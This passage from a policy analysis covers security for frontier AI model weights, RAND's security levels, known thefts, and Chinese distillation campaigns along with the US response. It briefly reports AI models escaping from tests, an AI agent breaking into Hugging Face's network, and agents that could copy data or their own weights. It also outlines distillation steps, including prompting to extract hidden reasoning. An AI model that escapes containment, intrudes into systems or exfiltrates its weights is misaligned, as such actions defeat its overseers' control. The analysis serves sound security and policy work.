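NSA and its partners write that weights "uniquely represent" the result of costly inputs, and RAND uses the same two words and lists nearly the same inputs. Both also argue that defences must be comprehensive because attack methods are so varied. The guidance cites 19 works, none by RAND, and it appeared before RAND's final report. But RAND had released an interim report in 2023, which the agencies' staff may well have read. RAND also drew on government guidance for its final version, so it could have taken the wording from the agencies instead. The resemblance suggests contact between the two groups but doesn't show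 which one borrowed from the other.

### RAND's work since 2024

RAND now thinks an SL5 facility is possible for some purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a site that runs trained models and could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components.

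Such a site has fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. It would not protect a model during training. The 2024 obstacle therefore remains for a company that wants to serve millions of customers and update its model every few weeks. RAND describes a design and recommends building a prototype next.

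*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with the losses that a site must prevent and derives rules for its design from them, whereas the 2024 team started with known attacks and collected defences against them. Rules derived this way could also protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Others are turning the levels into standards. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of requirements for data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They belong to a task force that works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on that work and on a RAND standard for SL3. The same month, NIST issued *AI Data Center Security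 Analysis* (2026), a draft study of threats and security gaps. The study carries out the Trump administration's request, in its AI Action Plan, for standards for high-security data centres, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

RAND has also extended the scale to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are much harder to guard than weights because an employee can give away a training trick in a short conversation, while limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of terabytes of weights. The team found 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new to this report, including drawing information out of staff in casual talk and hiring former employees. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of a valuable method.

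A developer could reach SL5 for its weights and still lose much of its lead if someone stole its methods. A thief with the computers and engineers to use a stolen method could improve every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model.

### What developers can stop

Several developers have policies that tie security to how dangerous a model is, often by naming the attackers the developer intends to stop. In 2024 RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had made voluntary commitments but that their approaches were inconsistent.

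RAND's levels show which attackers a company's security commitment doesn't cover. A commitment to SL2 covers neither insiders nor states. SL3 covers insiders but not a state operation aimed at the company, and SL4 covers such an operation unless it is one of the state's top priorities.

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, says that his work on weights set a standard now used in many frontier laboratories. That is RAND's view of its own influence, and a laboratory can use the scale without having reached any particular level on it. An outside report from 2025, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that neither data centres nor the laboratories could stop a state from stealing weights. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the teams training and testing models work under great time pressure and have something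 like the security culture of a graduate computer science lab. He was explaining how AI models had escaped from tests, but a company that can't contain its own models would probably also struggle to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### Who should close the gap

In their Foreign Affairs essay *America's Endangered AI*, Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis (2026) argue for a larger government role. Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, was among those RAND consulted in 2024. They want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would let CISA set and enforce basic security requirements. They would also give some company staff security clearances, place officials inside the major laboratories, and establish one binding set of minimum controls for weight storage, training systems and insider access. They cite Anthropic as a model, which reportedly requires several employees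 to approve access to its most sensitive weights.

The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes work closer to Luber's old job. It calls on intelligence agencies to find out which developers foreign states are targeting and to warn those developers. It also calls on the NSA, CISA and the FBI to regularly publish voluntary guidelines on protecting unreleased models, a subject the 2024 guidance largely leaves out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the country would have the option of SL5 protection in case it becomes strategically important.

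Part of the case for government help is that a laboratory can hire excellent engineers but can't read foreign intelligence reports or run government background checks. A laboratory also bears only part of the harm from a theft, because the theft damages national security too, so it is likely to spend too little on prevention.

The best reply is that governments lose secrets too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Placing officials in laboratories would also give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. But these points mainly concern how the government should help. For example, it can warn a company that it is a target without having access to the company's weights.

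Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and listed familiar ones such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. He thought strengthening existing channels for sharing information would be faster than creating new institutions, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He said he was not advocating specific policies, and most of his testimony concerned distillation and the use of AI for hacking rather than the theft of weights.

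His approach would probably do a lot of good quickly. Saxe similarly thinks that in AI safety, laboratories should first do what they already know how to do. But RAND found that standard practice is not enough against states. Every control on Meserole's list appears by SL3, and most of the measures that distinguish SL4 and SL5 are ones few companies have a commercial reason to adopt. Saxe expects market pressure to produce some safety and thinks regulation will probably have to supply the rest.

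Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and healthcare, then compared four ways of organising the protection of model weights. They concluded that legally binding standards would give the most protection and were the most likely to reach a level that could stop states, but would cost companies the most. A scheme for firms that sell to the federal government would be less of a burden but would not cover other firms. An industry certificate would probably set weaker requirements to attract members. Voluntary cooperation scored lowest on security, though it could give developers threat intelligence, government penetration tests and help with vetting staff.

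Strict security could also slow the research it is meant to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels to change how a laboratory works, with sealed facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, a company that halves its pace to prevent theft may lose its lead anyway.

This objection is stronger for ideas than for weights. Researchers need to talk to each other, but according to RAND most of their work doesn't require them to read the full weight file, so a well-designed interface could protect it with a modest loss of speed. Delay also has drawbacks, because companies are building AI data centres now. The think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, and sometimes can't be added later.

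## Known thefts and the US response to Chinese model copying

No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The known thefts mostly involved other company secrets. The US government's recent public measures against China have focused on distillation, which copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers, without taking the weights.

### Thefts on the public record

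Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

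The clearest case with a Chinese connection is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken documents about the chips and software in the supercomputers that Google uses to train and run AI models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government ordered it.

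According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Documents are much smaller than model weights, so the uploads would not have produced the spike in traffic that Luber described to Cyber Focus. Ding also had legitimate access to what he took, and network segmentation is least effective against people with such access.

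Model weights have also leaked, though not to any known spy. In January 2024 someone posted a model with 70 billion weights online, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was compressed, which makes a model easier to move. A defence contractor with a licensed model could suffer the same kind of leak.

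The lack of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may never notice that a spy has copied its weights, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's much smaller breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. An intelligence agency that found an American model on a Chinese military network would probably hide the discovery to protect its source. The thief also has good reason to use the model in private, since outsiders might recognise a published copy, as they did with Mistral's.

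### How distillation works

Distillation begins with access to a stronger model, the "teacher". Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, described how Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts, query an American model in bulk and train their own models on the replies. A developer who wanted a better programming model might proceed as follows:

1. Write several hundred thousand programming problems, or have another model write them.
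2. Send them to the teacher through many accounts and save the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. Throw out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the new model, the "student", on the rest. The training program shows the student each problem and adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer.

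The student has its own weights, which may be arranged quite differently from the teacher's. It tends to improve most on the kinds of problem in the collection. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer, not only what the answer is. American developers therefore often hide their models' full reasoning, and distillers write prompts to draw it out.

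| | Stealing weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the servers that hold the file, or an insider | Customer accounts, often under false names |
| What the copier gets | The working model | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Work still to do | Find computers to run it | Filter the answers and train the student |
| Main defence | Restrict and watch access to the file | Spot and block suspicious customers |

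Distillation is a common technique. Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that large AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil companies' models for research. The American complaint is about developers who use fraudulent accounts and break the terms of service to build competing products.

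The Chinese companies accused of distillation probably don't have the weights of the models they query. A company that had Claude's weights could query its own copy as often as it liked and wouldn't need to pay for millions of answers through disguised accounts. A Chinese intelligence service might still have the weights and not share them.

### The September 2026 advisory

American companies made the first detailed accusations. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI wrote to members of the House China committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models by new, disguised methods. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

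The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

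They also link specific companies to specific models. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. MiniMax also redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

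Much of the traffic went through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that pass queries to American models and hide the queries' origin. Lawfare reports that professors, students and hobbyists also use them, at prices 70 to 90 percent below the official ones. Some stations cover part of their costs by selling logs of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model makers. A developer can then distil a model using questions that real people asked for their own purposes, and studying those questions would not reveal that they would later be used for distillation.

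The advisory's specific attributions make it more useful than a general warning, but some of them are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, a few weeks after V3. The list includes Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), all of which came out too late to help train the original R1 or V3. The agencies may be counting later updates that DeepSeek issued under the same names, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were still released after the period the agencies give. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, among Moonshot's alleged targets.

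The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that the figure understates the cost of building such a model, but they don't estimate how much distillation saved.

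Their only claim about Beijing's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness would be unsurprising for campaigns of this size, and it falls well short of the state theft Nakasone warned about in 2023.

### Replies and doubts

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called similar White House claims in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Neither embassy statement addresses the details about accounts and models. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

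A more substantial dispute is over how much distillation contributes to the companies' models. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it is central to the companies' work. But a company could collect billions of tokens and get only a modest improvement from them. Just Security notes that outsiders struggle to measure the gain, which probably varies with the ability being copied and the skill of the copier. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. This concession is more persuasive because his employer is one of the alleged victims. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that changes in training are making it less important.

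Some evidence from November, however, suggests that distillation speeds up Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company still released GLM-5.4 that month, using a new design on top of an existing model, so distillation doesn't seem to account for everything Chinese developers can do.

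Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so punishing them could affect the many Americans who use their models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models because they are cheap and capable, and users can run them on their own hardware. After an AI agent broke into its network in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because safety filters on the leading American models blocked the work. Hugging Face ran the model itself, so it also didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

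Uren accepts that open weights carry their own risks. Users can quickly remove the safeguards, and he expects such models to become capable of serious hacking soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says distillation also lets foreign companies strip out security protections, and that the resulting models are cheaper but do not match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

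### Memoranda, sanctions and chip rules

Kratsios set out the administration's policy on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises it. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but he named no company. He promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. On punishment, he promised only to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

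The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would go further, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and their names would go on a public list. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms generally can't supply without a licence. The president could also freeze their property, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives him something to bargain with.

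The threats became more specific in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kratsios accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reports. Before these threats, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

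The US has since tried to restrict Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, through a Commerce Department licensing rule that took effect on 19 November. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule hinders distillation indirectly, because a company with a large collection of stolen answers still needs chips to train a model on them. It would also slow a company that had never distilled anything, and it would affect a thief who needed somewhere to run stolen weights.

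### Whether guarding the weights would have helped

Controls on stored weights would not have stopped these campaigns, because the distillers did not need the weights file. They sent questions to the developers' servers, which loaded the weights and answered as they would for any customer. If a developer sells public access to a model, others can copy the model's abilities this way even if the developer encrypts the file, keeps its key in an HSM, requires two engineers to approve an export and houses the model in a secure building.

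Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. A billion tokens of English text takes up roughly 4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the contractor's model described earlier. The text also goes out in small pieces to thousands of addresses, as part of the service customers pay for.

Other, more relevant parts of the 2024 guidance tell organisations to log a model's inputs and outputs and to watch for attempts to draw data out of it or to collect its responses in bulk. That is reasonably easy for a contractor whose model serves 200 known employees. It is harder for a public service with millions of customers, where a distiller can divide the work among many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. Spread over three months, that would be around seven a day, fewer than many honest customers send.

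The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend looking for patterns across accounts. They advise developers to flag new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and to compare each subscription's price with its usage. They also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they see, because distillers switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Companies have been slow to share this information, partly because they fear breaking antitrust law. To address this, Just Security calls for official guidance, followed by a legal safe harbour. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would organise the sharing.

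The agencies' most contentious proposal is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning, without telling them. Secrecy matters because a distiller who noticed would move to another account. The agencies say the companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the alterations would have to be hard to spot but still spoil the training data.

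Honest customers would inevitably receive some of those answers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four in five of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers. A company could wrongly flag fewer customers by acting only when several signs appear together, but it would miss more distillers. The agencies recommend telling legitimate safety researchers about changes, but this helps only if the company can recognise those researchers.

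### The NSA's work since Luber left

The advisory appeared more than 15 months after Luber's retirement. It is much more direct than the guidance the NSA and its partners issued in 2024, during his first weeks as director, which referred to unnamed "malicious cyber actors". In the 2026 advisory, the NSA and two other US agencies named a country, six companies and the American models each company had allegedly copied.

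The NSA's AI unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, still has much the same three aims as when Luber described them. *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the center's field as protecting training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". This definition covers the theft of weights, and the word "abilities" arguably covers distillation too.

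On 20 October 2026 the center joined NIST, CISA and others in issuing ten practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. NSA (2026) describes incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions its user did not intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data to an unauthorised place. The 2024 guidance was mostly about protecting the model from intruders. An agent that can move data by itself could in principle also copy weights, including its own, and it would already be inside the developer's network.

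The NSA has also taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models. A senior official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Testing could show the agency which models would be most dangerous in foreign hands. If it involved handing over weights, each copy would need as much protection as the original. Testing through an interface would avoid that problem.

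DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum in June had told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Luber's directorate had offered advice on weights mainly to organisations that ran other companies' models. The memorandum extends the government's concern to the developers' own models, where a theft of weights would do the most damage.
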